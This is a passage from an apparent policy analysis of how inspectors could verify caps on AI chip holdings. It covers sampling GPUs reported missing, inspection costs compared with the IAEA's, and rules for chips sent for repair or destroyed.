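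Neither design catches the violator in the last row by counting alone, so the verifier also needs routine inspections that don't depend on the trigger. Inspections would catch this violator almost at once. About 170 of the 189 missing chips are hidden, so the first missing chip an inspector asked to see would be a hidden one about 90% of the time.

A single strict limit does have the advantage of requiring no access to the building. If an operator or a state won't admit inspectors, a higher limit for invalidity would just let it hide more chips. The two-level design should therefore include a deadline. For example, if the operator hasn't let inspectors see the chosen chips within a day, the attestation becomes invalid even if the count is below 380.

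### The cost and secrecy of inspections

Checking only missing chips would take few inspectors. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators bring them to a central location. At that rate, one inspector could check a monthly sample of 11 and visit all 700 or so GPUs missing for more than 30 days, with time to spare. A monthly sample of 4,500 from the whole inventory would take 54 inspectors for a single cluster. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

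Unannounced visits to a remote data centre would cost more than these figures, because an inspector may travel for a day to see three chips. Operators may also object to letting outsiders near their equipment. Shavit suggests that they could remove a server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral inspection site. This works well for examining logs, but it has a serious weakness when checking missing chips, because the operator could collect a hidden chip from another building and deliver it with the rest. The inspector would learn that the operator hadn't sold the chip, but not where it had been.

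States have accepted intrusive visits before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. It adds that states probably care less about AI security currently than about nuclear security, and may be less willing to accept burdensome verification. Visits to missing chips may be easier to agree on than general inspections, since a failed GPU isn't processing anyone's data and the inspector needs to see only a few racks.

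### Returned and destroyed chips

Some missing chips won't be in the data centre. If faulty GPUs spend two weeks with the manufacturer, as in the earlier example, most of the missing chips could be there or in transit. If the verifier left these chips out of its sample, a violator could hide diverted chips by claiming they were away for repair. The IAEA describes a similar method in nuclear accounting, in which a plant conceals a diversion by using unverified discards or transfers to waste to adjust its material unaccounted for.

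A better rule is to keep the case open until the manufacturer confirms that it has received the chip with that serial number. The verifier can then include the manufacturer's repair centre in its random inspections. These inspections matter most when the manufacturer and the operator are in the same country, because a government that wanted to hide chips could pressure both.

Destroyed chips are harder to check because an inspector may be unable to identify them. Suppose a fire left 12 of the 240 missing GPUs without readable serial numbers. A random sample of 11 missing GPUs would include at least one of those 12 about 44% of the time. If the verifier treated every unidentifiable chip as hidden, an honest operator would often appear to be cheating.

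The operator should therefore report the destruction promptly and keep the remains, so that inspectors can at least count and weigh them. Any chips the inspectors still can't match to a serial number should count towards the annual limit on unconfirmed removals.
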